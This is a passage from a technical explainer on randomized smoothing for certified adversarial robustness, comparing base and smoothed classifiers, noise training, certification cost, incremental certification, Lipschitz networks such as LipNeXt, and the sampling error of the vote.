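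Maho and colleagues also show a shift in a real network. Starting from an ImageNet photograph, they used an attack to find a nearby point on the boundary of a ResNet-50. They then continued in the same direction for a further distance of about 4.0 before the smoothed classifier changed its answer. Along that stretch, f no longer returned the original class but g still did. This is one image and one direction, but it shows that g can be right where f is wrong. If photographs tend to lie where f's boundary curves away from them, smoothing moves the boundary outwards, so the nearest error is farther away.

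### Regions that shrink

The sphere is a mild case because its radius is so large. Smaller regions lose much more of their volume. Mohapatra and colleagues, whose result on regions that vanish entirely came up earlier, also study what happens before that point. They call a region bounded if it fits inside some ball, and say that it shrinks if the smallest ball that holds it becomes smaller after smoothing. They prove that a bounded region inside a ball of radius ρ must shrink once

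σ > ρ√c / √(2(d − 1)),

where c is the number of classes. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For a ball-shaped region with two classes, direct calculation shows that any amount of noise causes shrinkage. In 3,072 dimensions a ball of radius 1 shrinks to a radius of about 0.96 at σ = 0.005, 0.83 at σ = 0.01 and 0.56 at σ = 0.015. An input halfway between the centre and the edge of the original ball is 0.5 from f's boundary, and at σ = 0.016 g already assigns it to the other class.

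Some decision regions narrow to a tip at one end and extend forever at the other. Mohapatra and colleagues model them as cones and measure how far smoothing makes the tip recede. With two classes, smoothing shrinks any cone narrower than a half-space, which has a half-angle of 90 degrees. With more classes, their theorem covers cones with half-angles up to 76.7 degrees for MNIST, 83.2 for CIFAR-10 and 75.2 for ImageNet, so even very blunt cones qualify. The tip recedes by a distance proportional to σ, because a cone has no length scale of its own.

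Suppose there are two classes and f's region for one of them is a cone with a half-angle of 80 degrees in 3,072 dimensions. The theorem guarantees that smoothing moves the cone's tip inward by at least 3.5σ. Direct calculation gives 9.8σ, or about 2.4 at σ = 0.25. A point on the cone's axis just under 2.4 from the original tip is also nearly 2.4 from the nearest part of f's boundary. No perturbation shorter than about 2.4 changes f's answer there, yet g returns the other class. The cone's sides are only 10 degrees from a flat boundary, for which f and g would agree everywhere.

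The proofs count a point as belonging to a class after smoothing if the class gets at least 1/c of the votes, where c is the number of classes. No class can win with less, so this definition overstates the class's smoothed region, and the true loss is at least as large as the loss in the theorems.

Noise training partly offsets this shrinkage because, Mohapatra and colleagues argue, it expands compact classes more than spread-out ones. At high noise levels the expansion can go too far, and some compact classes expand into regions that belong to others.

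### What noise training changes and what the vote changes

Noise training and smoothing are usually used together, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) separates their effects.

Their theory replaces the noise-trained network with a simple stand-in. At every point of the input space, each training image adds weight to its own label, equal to the density there of the noise centred on that image, and the stand-in outputs the label with the greatest total weight. They prove that a critical noise level exists for any given set of training images. Below it, each image outweighs all the others combined at its own location, so the stand-in can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training images. Above it, the others outweigh at least one image at that image's location, so the stand-in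 cannot reproduce the assignment that labels that image −1 and all the rest +1.

A small example has nine points in the plane, one labelled −1 and eight labelled +1, with noise spread evenly over a disc around each point. If the disc has radius 1/8, noise from the other points doesn't reach the −1 point, and it keeps its label. If the radius is 2, noise from three +1 points reaches it, and they outvote it. Noise training alone therefore puts an isolated image with an unusual label at risk of misclassification, even before the vote over noisy copies at test time. The theorem concerns a stand-in for a trained network, and a real network could behave differently.

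Gao and colleagues tested networks of 4 to 110 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and ImageNet. The smoothed classifier labeled each image by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies. The experiments varied the noise level and compared three arrangements.

- Smoothing a network trained without noise caused a severe drop in accuracy at a lower noise level than smoothing a noise-trained network did. By the time the vote gave useful protection against attack, accuracy on clean images had already fallen.
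- Smoothing a noise-trained network kept accuracy up for longer, but accuracy still fell steadily as σ rose. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed at the same time.
- Running a noise-trained network without smoothing gave accuracy under attack comparable to that of the smoothed version, especially at low noise. In two of the plotted comparisons the curves almost overlap at some noise levels.

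These results suggest that f and g agree more often when f is trained with noise. A network trained on clean images has decision boundaries that fit those images, and the vote over noisy copies moves them. A network trained with noise has already learned to classify noisy copies, so the vote moves its boundaries less.

The gap between the two classifiers remains when the training labels are random. Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random digit as its label, trained a network with noise for 200 epochs, and repeated this 30 times. Test accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance level. With no noise the networks memorised all the training labels, and training accuracy fell as the noise increased. At every noise level the smoothed classifier g scored lower on the training images than the base network f. Both use the same weights and were tested on the same clean images, so the difference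 in accuracy must come from images on which they disagree. Random labels are an extreme case because similar images no longer tend to share a label, so a vote over an image's neighbourhood can only blur what the network has memorised.

### Two accuracies do not give the rate of disagreement

The direct measure of disagreement is the share of test images where f(x) ≠ g(x). Gao, Maho, Mohapatra and their colleagues report accuracies but not this share, and the accuracies set only loose limits on it. If f is right on a share a of the images and g on a share b, they disagree on at least |a − b| of the images, because they differ wherever only one of them is right. They disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), because they agree wherever both are right.

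| Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g | Least possible disagreement | Most possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| 90% | 87% | 3% | 23% |
| 76% | 64% | 12% | 60% |
| 67% | 67% | 0% | 66% |

The lower limit is informative when smoothing greatly reduces accuracy. Maho and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained without noise, and its accuracy fell by 3 points at σ = 0.05 and by 12 points at σ = 0.15. So f and g disagreed on at least 3% and 12% of the images, respectively. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network, also trained without noise, at σ = 0.25. The base network got at least 78% of the images right in every class, but the smoothed classifier got 0% right in eight of the ten classes. The two therefore disagreed on at least 78% of the images in those eight classes.

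The lower limit on disagreement is zero when f and g have the same accuracy, but they can still give different answers. Suppose 6% of the test images fall in the strip between their boundaries, where f returns A and g returns B, and half of these images are truly in class A and half in class B. Each classifier is then right on half of the strip, or 3% of all test images. Since f and g agree everywhere else, their accuracies are equal even though they give different answers on 6% of the test images.

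Two equally accurate classifiers can make errors on different inputs. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a base classifier, built from decision trees and trained on clean data, with a smoothed classifier that votes over 50 random passes. It concludes that smoothing improves robustness "without sacrificing accuracy". Even with equal accuracy, the smoothed classifier could miss malicious files that the base classifier catches, and catch others that the base classifier misses.

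Counting the disagreements takes little extra compute, since f needs only one more pass per image on top of the thousands that the vote requires. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating certified radii with a surrogate model, saves the base network's clean prediction for analysis in its baseline experiments but computes certified accuracy from the smoothed prediction alone. Abstentions by the sampled classifier need a separate count because they are neither agreements nor disagreements. If a test on 500 images found no disagreement, the true disagreement rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

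*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) comes close to directly measuring agreement between the smoothed classifier and the base network, but uses a different kind of noise. It describes each bird photograph with ten yes-or-no concepts and flips each concept at random with probability ρ. A generator turns the altered concepts back into an image, and one of two networks classifies it. The test set contains 400 images on which the two networks agreed. The smoothed predictions matched the reference labels on nearly every image at ρ = 0.05, but at ρ = 0.30 they matched on 12.5% of the images for one network and 9% for the other.

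Much of this drop comes from the change in the chance that no concept flips. At ρ = 0.05 that chance is 60%. If the generator always produces the same image from the same concepts, that image alone gets a majority of the votes, so the smoothed answer must match the network's answer on it. At ρ = 0.30 the chance is under 3%. Gaussian noise on pixels has no setting like ρ = 0.05, because the clean image has zero probability of being sampled at any σ > 0.

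### When the output is a path

Unlike labels, numerical predictions can differ by any amount, and averaging them can produce an output that the base model would almost never return. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) studies models whose output is random even for a fixed input. In its main example, the model predicts the path of another car at a junction, where the driver may turn left before an oncoming vehicle passes or wait. Smoothing for numerical outputs usually averages the predictions on noisy copies of the input, and the average of these two paths matches neither.

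An improved version called α-smoothing sorts the outputs in each coordinate, discards a fraction α at each end, and averages the rest. This protects against outliers, but it can still merge two likely outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a model returns a value near −3 with probability 0.4 and near +3 with probability 0.6. With 30 samples and α = 0.4, trimming removes 12 values at each end and leaves six. The result depends on how many of the six come from each group, so it clusters around seven values from −3 to +3. By the binomial formula, about 40% of the results fall between the two groups, where the base model returns almost nothing. Only about 2% fall near −3, although the base model returns values there 40% of the time.

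Their own method, clustered α-smoothing, keeps the groups apart.

1. It runs the base model on noisy copies of the input.
2. It sorts the outputs into clusters with any clustering algorithm.
3. It trims and averages the outputs within each cluster.
4. It returns one of the cluster averages at random, with a probability proportional to the size of the cluster.

The certificate covers a box around each cluster. For every input within distance r of x, it gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output falls in one of the boxes. This bound is based on the lower bound from the classification theorem, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), applied to the share p of noisy outputs in each box.

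The driving experiment used recordings from a simulator in which people decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle. The base model predicted a car's path over the next two seconds from its last ten positions. Figueiredo and colleagues compared three kinds of smoothing on 200 inputs. In the safety test, the simulated driver went ahead if the smoothed model gave at least a 95% probability that the other car would stay. Going ahead counted as risky if the other car also went in the recording. The researchers also measured the Wasserstein distance between the outputs of the smoothed and base models, which is roughly the smallest average distance that one model's predictions must be moved to match the other's.

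| Smoothing method | Risky decisions | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.5% | 4.70 |
| α-smoothing | 16.5% | 5.18 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 2.5% | 3.80 |

Clustered smoothing has a distance 27% below that of α-smoothing. The abstract calls this a distance to the ground truth, but the experiment measures the distance to the base model's output on noisy inputs. The result therefore shows that clustering preserves more of what the model predicts under noise, but not how close the smoothed output is to the model's prediction on the clean input. The risk figures also need care, because the test doesn't count safe gaps that the driver missed, so a driver who never went ahead would have a risk rate of zero. The two averaging methods were often nearly certain that the other car would stay, whereas clustering kept some probability on its going, so the simulated driver went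 ahead less readily with clustering.

In the second experiment, a learned controller flew a simulated quadrotor past 14 obstacles to a goal. From the starting position it could pass through either of two gaps, and the average of the two actions steered it into an obstacle. In one run of 100 flights, the base controller crashed 36 times, the α-smoothed controller 41 times and the clustered one 10 times. The paper's headline figure is a 90% lower collision rate than earlier smoothing, but in this run the clustered controller's rate was 76% lower than the α-smoothed controller's. It also crashed far less than the base controller, so departing from the base controller's behaviour helped here. The certificate covers the controller's output at each step, not the whole flight.

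Figueiredo and colleagues also compared the smoothed quadrotor controllers with the base controller on clean inputs, the numerical counterpart of checking whether f(x) = g(x). They sampled 10,000 states and measured the Wasserstein distance between each smoothed controller and the base controller. Where the base controller had one main action, the two smoothing methods performed about equally well. Where it had two distinct actions, the average distance was 2.49 for α-smoothing and 1.49 for the clustered version, about 40% lower.

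In their section on limitations, they warn against using the method "if parity with the base regressor is crucial", for example in simulations of physics and dynamical systems. Someone running such a simulator wants the outcome for one particular starting state, but a smoothed simulator combines the outcomes of many nearby states.

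## Running the base network alone

A smoothed simulator or controller gives different outputs from the model inside it, so someone who needs the model's own outputs can run f once and skip the vote. Skipping the vote also saves compute. Developers can certify a test set once before release, but the vote would have to run for every prediction afterwards. The vote and the single pass use the same weights, so a team can certify g on 500 images and then serve users with f.

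### What the vote costs

On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. The 110 seconds was spent on 100,000 passes through a ResNet-50, at about 1.1 milliseconds each. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days.

Most of the 110 seconds is spent computing the radius. PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius, took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 passes and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 passes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. When serving users, the choice is therefore between about a millisecond for a single pass and 0.15 seconds for a 100-pass vote. The difference hardly matters for one photograph, but for a service that handles a million images a day, single passes would keep the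 card busy for about 18 minutes and 100-pass votes for about 42 hours.

Hardware has improved since 2019, but networks have also grown. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed standard certification on data-centre GPUs and on small devices. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, timed a much larger model, LLaVA 1.6, which replies in text to an image and a text prompt.

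| Network and hardware | Passes | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | 100 | 0.15 s |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | 100,000 | 110 s |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, A100 (2026) | 100,000 | 123.5 s |
| SqueezeNet on CIFAR-10, Raspberry Pi 4 (2026) | 100,000 | 690.9 s |
| LLaVA 1.6, four A100s (2025) | up to 50 | about 1.6 s |
| LLaVA 1.6, four A100s (2025) | 100 | 2.8 s |
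| LLaVA 1.6, four A100s (2025) | 1,000 | 38 s |

With LLaVA, a vote over as many as about 50 copies takes about as long as a single answer because the GPUs process the copies in parallel. The GPUs still do 50 times the work for 50 copies, and Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a production system may fill the same batch with other users' requests.

They also estimate how much radius a small vote gives up. If most images have a high vote share, n samples recover roughly

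1 − 1.64z/√n

of the average radius that unlimited sampling would give, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. That is 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In their experiments, 100 samples gave about half the radius of 10,000. A developer can therefore choose among many sizes of vote between one pass and 100,000.

With a model that writes text, a single pass also produces a different kind of output from the one certified. Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image, collect one reply per noisy copy, and have a second language model judge each reply as harmful or harmless. The certificate covers the majority judgement, but the user wants a reply, which has to come from a single pass. If 90% of the replies to noisy copies are harmless, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64, but the other 10% are harmful and the reply to the clean image could be too.

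To avoid the repeated passes, Lin and colleagues run the network once, use its derivatives at x to estimate how noise would spread the class scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate. This cuts certification time on ImageNet from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. They report 46.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 for a network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a vote share of at least 97.7%. Yet when they count real votes for networks trained without noise, the correct class wins a secure majority on only 0.4% of the images. The estimated vote shares are therefore far from the real ones, and the radii are not certificates for g. This is probably because the derivatives describe the network only near x, while the noisy copies lie far from it.

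### Which call returns the vote

In Cohen and colleagues' pseudocode, PREDICT and CERTIFY take the network f as an argument. Both return the result of a vote over f's classifications of noisy copies of the input, and neither runs f on the clean input. A developer who loads the trained weights and calls the network directly gets a class for every image, with no warning that the vote was skipped.

Software libraries can offer noise training without the vote. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents IBM's library of attacks and defences, lists Gaussian data augmentation as a defence. The library's class for this adds noisy copies of images to a dataset, mainly for training. It does no voting at prediction time, so a network trained on the enlarged dataset still classifies each image in one pass.

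Researchers used noise training as a defence on its own before they used it to prepare networks for certification. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed it because Gaussian noise around each training image encourages the network to lose confidence gradually as an input moves away from that image, and because drawing noise takes much less computation than constructing adversarial examples.

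### What noise training gives on its own

f has no certificate at any radius once the vote is gone, since it can change its answer well inside g's certified radius. What remains is whatever resistance to attack noise training has given f. Only attacks can measure that resistance, and few published experiments attack a noise-trained network directly and give numbers.

Even without an attacker, the base network may also misclassify clean images. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions hardly overlap, so training only on noisy copies gives the network no examples that resemble a clean photograph.

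Cohen and colleagues plot their certificates beside the accuracy of a separate network under attack. That network has f's architecture but was trained on clean images, so the results don't measure f's own resistance. The attack, DeepFool, looks for the shortest path to the decision boundary in L2 distance. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was substantially higher than this network's accuracy under attack. The smoothed classifier used both noise training and voting, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

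The experiments of Gao and colleagues, described earlier, separate the effect of the vote from that of noise training. At low noise levels, the vote added little to a noise-trained network's accuracy under attack. Ford and colleagues used 100-step attacks and found that noise training increased the distance to the nearest error less than adversarial training did.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) suggests why the gain is small. If a network's scores changed at a constant rate, the change per pixel needed to alter its answer would be

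lead / (sum of the absolute slopes of the lead, over all pixels),

where the lead is the gap between the top two scores. Noise training widened the lead and made the slopes slightly smaller, which gave a small gain in robustness. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully confident, reduced the slopes but shrank the lead so much that robustness fell slightly. Combining the two made the slopes much smaller and produced a large gain. These slopes describe the network only at the image itself, so an attack may still find a steeper path nearby.

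Two other experiments come from outside image classification.

- *Radio signals.* *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) added ten noisy copies of each signal to the training data and didn't use a vote. With σ = 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every attack power in the test. Noise with a large variance made it worse.
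- *Network intrusion.* *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attacked a noise-trained detector with and without a vote over 20 noisy copies at σ = 0.25. The vote reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another.

The intrusion result is the most direct measurement of what the vote adds, but the attack was weak because it used adversarial examples built against a different model, based on decision trees, instead of the detector itself. An attack that used the detector's own gradients might succeed more often against both versions and change the gap between them.

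The attack also has to target the classifier that will be used. Salman and colleagues attack a smoothed classifier by averaging the network's class probabilities over as many as 128 noisy copies of the image and moving the image in the direction that lowers the average for the correct class. An attack on f follows the gradient from a single pass through the network. Accuracy under their attack therefore applies to the smoothed classifier, and f's accuracy under attack could be higher or lower.

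They also find that standard adversarial training of f gives good accuracy under attack but noticeably weaker certificates than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Adversarial training is therefore worth considering for a team that plans to run f alone, because it is designed to protect a single pass, though it doesn't provide a certificate either.

### Black-box attacks on the smoothed classifier

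Maho and colleagues tested whether the vote itself stops attackers. They compared several versions of a ResNet-50 on 200 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Two versions smoothed a network trained on clean images, with σ = 0.05 or 0.15. Another, called RandTrain, used a network retrained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25.

The three attacks, RayS, SurFree and HSJA, used only the class that the classifier returned. Each could submit up to 2,000 queries per image. The researchers recorded the L2 length of the perturbations that the attacks found.

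These perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, partly because the certificate assumes the worst possible f and partly because a small vote interferes with the attacks. All three attacks look for the decision boundary by binary search. They take a correctly classified point and a misclassified one, query the midpoint, and keep the half in which the class changes. Near the boundary, a vote over a few noisy copies can return different classes for the same image, and one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half.

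Resistance to all three attacks was better with fewer samples, but a large certified radius requires many samples. So the factor of 30 reflects both how far away the nearest error is and how hard it is for these attacks to find. An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need the binary search. When Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier with gradients, they found adversarial examples within twice the certified radius for about half of the certified images.

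More noise didn't help much either. RandTrain had larger certified radii than the clean-trained network smoothed at σ = 0.15, but the same accuracy and resistance to attack. Against RayS, it did worse than the original ResNet-50 without smoothing. Maho and colleagues don't say outright whether they attacked RandTrain with voting, but they probably did, because they report a noise level and a certified accuracy curve for it, and both describe a voting classifier. The RayS result is therefore weak evidence about a noise-trained network running alone.

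The boundaries of f and g were about 4.0 apart along one direction from one photograph, which is more direct evidence of what is lost without the vote. Even at σ = 0.25, the highest noise level tested, CERTIFY can't return a radius above about 0.95 with 100,000 samples. Running f alone therefore loses about four times as much distance along that line as any certificate could have guaranteed. But the attack chose the direction to suit f, so g may make an error closer to the photograph in another direction.

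### Changing the network after certification

Developers often modify a trained network before they deploy it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning removes the smallest weights, and fine-tuning continues training on new data. Each turns f into a new base network, f′, and the vote over f′ is a new smoothed classifier, g′. A certificate for g doesn't apply to g′, and certifying g′ from scratch takes as much computation as certifying g did.

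*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reuse the earlier work. The method relies on f and f′ giving the same answer on most noisy copies.

1. It certifies g in the usual way. For each image it stores the winning class A, the lower bound on p_A, f's answer on every noisy copy, and the random seeds that produced the noise.
2. It uses the seeds to recreate some of the noisy copies and runs f′ on them.
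3. It counts the copies on which f and f′ give different answers. From this it computes ζ, an upper confidence bound on the probability of a difference.
4. If p_A − ζ is above one half, it returns A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). Otherwise it abstains.

The subtraction covers the worst case, in which f returned A and f′ returned something else on every copy where their answers differ. The error probabilities of the two steps add up, so if each is 0.001, the result holds with probability at least 0.998.

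The method saves time because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate. To estimate a probability to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, the standard procedure needs about 41,500 samples if the true value is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. For 8-bit quantization, with 1,000 samples per image, the average ζ (the upper bound on how often f and f′ disagree) was 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for an ImageNet network. Both are close to the lowest 99% bound that 1,000 samples can give, about 0.005, so quantization changed very few answers.

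Subtracting ζ reduces the radius only slightly at a moderate vote share but more at a high one. With σ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.01, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.61 instead of 0.64, while a share of 99.5% gives 1.09 instead of 1.29. The program therefore certifies g′ directly, without using the stored bound, when that bound is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet.

For 500 CIFAR-10 images and an 8-bit ResNet-110, the method was about four times as fast, cutting certification time from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours at the same average radius. On ImageNet it was only 1.24 to 1.33 times as fast. When Ugare and colleagues pruned 20% of the weights of an ImageNet network, the method was slower than certifying the pruned network from scratch at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, because f and f′ disagreed more often.

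The theorem also applies to fine-tuning, which their experiments don't cover. If fine-tuning changes many of f's predictions, ζ becomes large and the program returns small radii or abstains. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same idea to vision-language models, reusing a certified model's certificates for models derived from it.

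Incremental certification does not certify f′ alone. ζ bounds how often f and f′ disagree on noisy copies of an image, so they can still give different answers on the clean image. If a team certifies the vote over the original network and then ships an 8-bit version that runs once per image, the certificate does not cover the shipped product. Incremental certification can account for the change of network, but only if the product also classifies by a vote over noisy copies.

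### Certifying the deployed network itself

A single pass can have its own certificate if there is a proven limit on how fast the network's scores change. With two classes, let s(x) be a score whose sign determines the class, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for it. The score has to change by |s(x)| to reach zero, and it can change by at most K per unit of distance, so the answer is fixed within

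R = |s(x)|/K.

With more classes, the same argument applies to the winning class's lead over each rival, and the radius is the smallest resulting distance. If the whole list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a constant of √2. A lead of 1.5 then certifies a radius of 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06. The calculation takes one pass and no random samples, and the certificate covers the network the user runs.

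A large lead does not guarantee much robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. In the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, the standard network's lead fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. Proving that the constant is small is hard. The usual bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so a network with 32 layers that each have a constant of 1.5 gets a bound above 400,000, even if its real sensitivity is much lower.

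*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, avoids this by giving every layer a constant of 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. An ordinary training step would destroy this property, so LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few matrix multiplications. At the end of each epoch, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

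The network must also combine information from different parts of an image. Convolutions normally do this, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it shifts the channel, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right. When they removed the shifts, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

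The table compares its ImageNet results at radius 1.0 with those of smoothing. The second and third rows come from a comparison by Lin and colleagues, in which the third row is the best result for a method that counts real votes.

| Classifier | Passes to certify an image | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
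| Standard smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Lin and colleagues) | 100,000 | 56.5% | 34.6% |
| Best smoothing method (Lin and colleagues) | 100,000 | 65.3% | 50.1% |
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Noise-trained f run once | – | varies | none |

Smoothing has much higher accuracy and certified accuracy, and it doesn't need a network with billions of parameters. It also leads at small radii. A second LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2% of images at that radius, while standard smoothing certifies 52.7% at the larger radius of 0.25. But the smoothing results are for g. With only one pass per image, smoothing gives no certificate, while LipNeXt still certifies 22.4% of images.

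The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt network trained with extra generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with 68.6% certified at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The best smoothed classifiers from Salman and colleagues, which also used extra data, certified 81% at 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. Salman and colleagues reported the best of many models at each radius, while the LipNeXt figures all come from one network.

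*LipNeXt* argues first that smoothing's certificates can be wrong, usually with a probability of up to 0.1% per image, which the paper considers unacceptable where security is critical. But this probability can be reduced with little loss of radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies return A at σ = 0.5, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the radius by only about 0.01. The paper's second argument, that smoothing needs thousands of passes per image, is much stronger. LipNeXt can certify each user's image as it arrives, while smoothing in practice certifies a sample of test images in advance.

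Smoothing works with any existing classifier, but LipNeXt's guarantee depends on its architecture, so a team has to train a new network. That network can't use the attention layers of a standard transformer, because their Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Training for a larger radius also lowers accuracy on clean images, which is 16 points lower for the radius 1.0 model than for the 0.14 model.

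Larger models still improve certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.1% to 22.4%. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised this accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers gave no gain.

A LipNeXt certificate also depends on the exact weights. Pruning or 8-bit quantization would leave the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and the team would have to compute a new bound on the Lipschitz constant before relying on any radius. That calculation uses only the weights, so the team can do it once for the whole network, whereas incremental smoothing needs new samples for every image.

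## The ideal vote and the program that estimates it

A deployed system that keeps the vote involves three classifiers: the network f, the ideal vote g and the sampled classifier that estimates g. The theorem is about g, but the system runs the sampled classifier.

Nobody can compute the vote share p_A exactly for a deep network, because f's region for class A has no simple description. Even a grid with only two points per coordinate would need 2^3,072 passes (more than 10^924) for one CIFAR-10 image. Random sampling is feasible because its error depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels, but some error always remains. If A's true share is 50.1% and B's is 49.9%, B still wins a vote over 100,000 noisy copies about a quarter of the time.

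### Random answers near the boundary

Maho and colleagues object that the certificate covers a classifier that "does not exist in practice". g is deterministic, whereas the sampled classifier draws new noise on every call, so its output for the same image can change. On g's boundary, where two classes have equal shares, the sampled classifier is equally likely to return either class, however large n is.

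How much this matters depends on the vote share. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, A's share could be as low as 63% at a distance of 1.0 from the image. g would still return A, but a single noisy pass would return A only 63% of the time. The table gives the binomial probabilities for larger votes, assuming two classes, for a plain majority and for PREDICT, which abstains unless the split is too uneven to be chance (here with α = 0.001).

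| Noisy passes | Plain majority returns A | PREDICT returns A | PREDICT abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| 25 | 91% | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 23% | 77% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With 100 passes, a plain majority vote fails to return A about once in 200 calls. PREDICT almost never returns the wrong class, but it usually abstains.

Because the sampled classifier's answers are random, Maho and colleagues redefine an adversarial example as having level P if the classifier's answer differs from g's answer on the original image with probability at least P. An attacker who needs only a 50% success rate can stop at g's boundary. To succeed on 80% of calls against a vote over 101 copies, the attacker needs a point where the wrong class has a share of about 54%. At σ = 0.5, that point is at least 0.05 beyond the boundary.

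Maho and colleagues conclude that the certified radius understates practical robustness even more than the theory suggests, which is true if an attacker needs the wrong answer reliably. But sampling reduces robustness for a user who needs the right answer reliably, because the program becomes unreliable before the input reaches g's boundary.

### One guarantee for the certificate, another for each prediction

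The objection is correct, but Cohen and colleagues had already connected the program to g with two propositions, one for CERTIFY and one for PREDICT. Both propositions use an error rate α, set to 0.001 in most of their experiments, but they give the probabilities of different events.

The proposition for CERTIFY guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, a run either abstains or returns a class and a radius such that g returns that class at every point within the radius. The only randomness is in the noise drawn during the run. Once the run ends, the certificate is either true or false for everyone who relies on it.

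The proposition for PREDICT guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, a single call on a single input either abstains or returns g's answer. Each call draws new noise, so its chance of error doesn't depend on whether earlier calls were wrong.

A user who receives an answer inside a certified ball relies on both the certificate and the prediction. Each is wrong with probability at most 0.001, so the chance of getting a class other than the certified one is at most 0.002. Among 500 certificates, up to 0.5 are false on average, and the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 39%. Over a million predictions, up to 1,000 answers on average differ from g's.

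Real error rates should be much lower than the guaranteed limit. PREDICT's chance of a wrong answer comes close to that limit only when the vote is nearly tied. If p_A is 63% and PREDICT uses 100 passes, it returns B only if B gets at least 67 votes, which happens about once in a billion calls. A certificate is false only if the confidence bound on p_A is too high and g changes its answer inside the overstated radius. The formula assumes the worst possible f, so g is often stable well beyond the certified radius.

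Neither proposition limits how often PREDICT abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can make the two leading classes almost tie, so that g still returns A but PREDICT abstains on most calls. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A stays ahead by a margin. For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, g's certified radius is 1.16, but the vote-share floor guarantees that PREDICT returns A on at least 99.9% of calls only within the following distances.

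| Passes per prediction | Distance within which PREDICT reliably returns A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.12 |

A service that certifies with 100,000 passes and answers with 100 loses more than a third of its certified radius if abstentions count as failures.

Sampling also affects the published accuracy figures. Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy because they count the images that CERTIFY certified, and a few of those certificates could be false. In an appendix, they show how to turn the count into a lower bound that holds with high probability, and they find the difference negligible when α is small.

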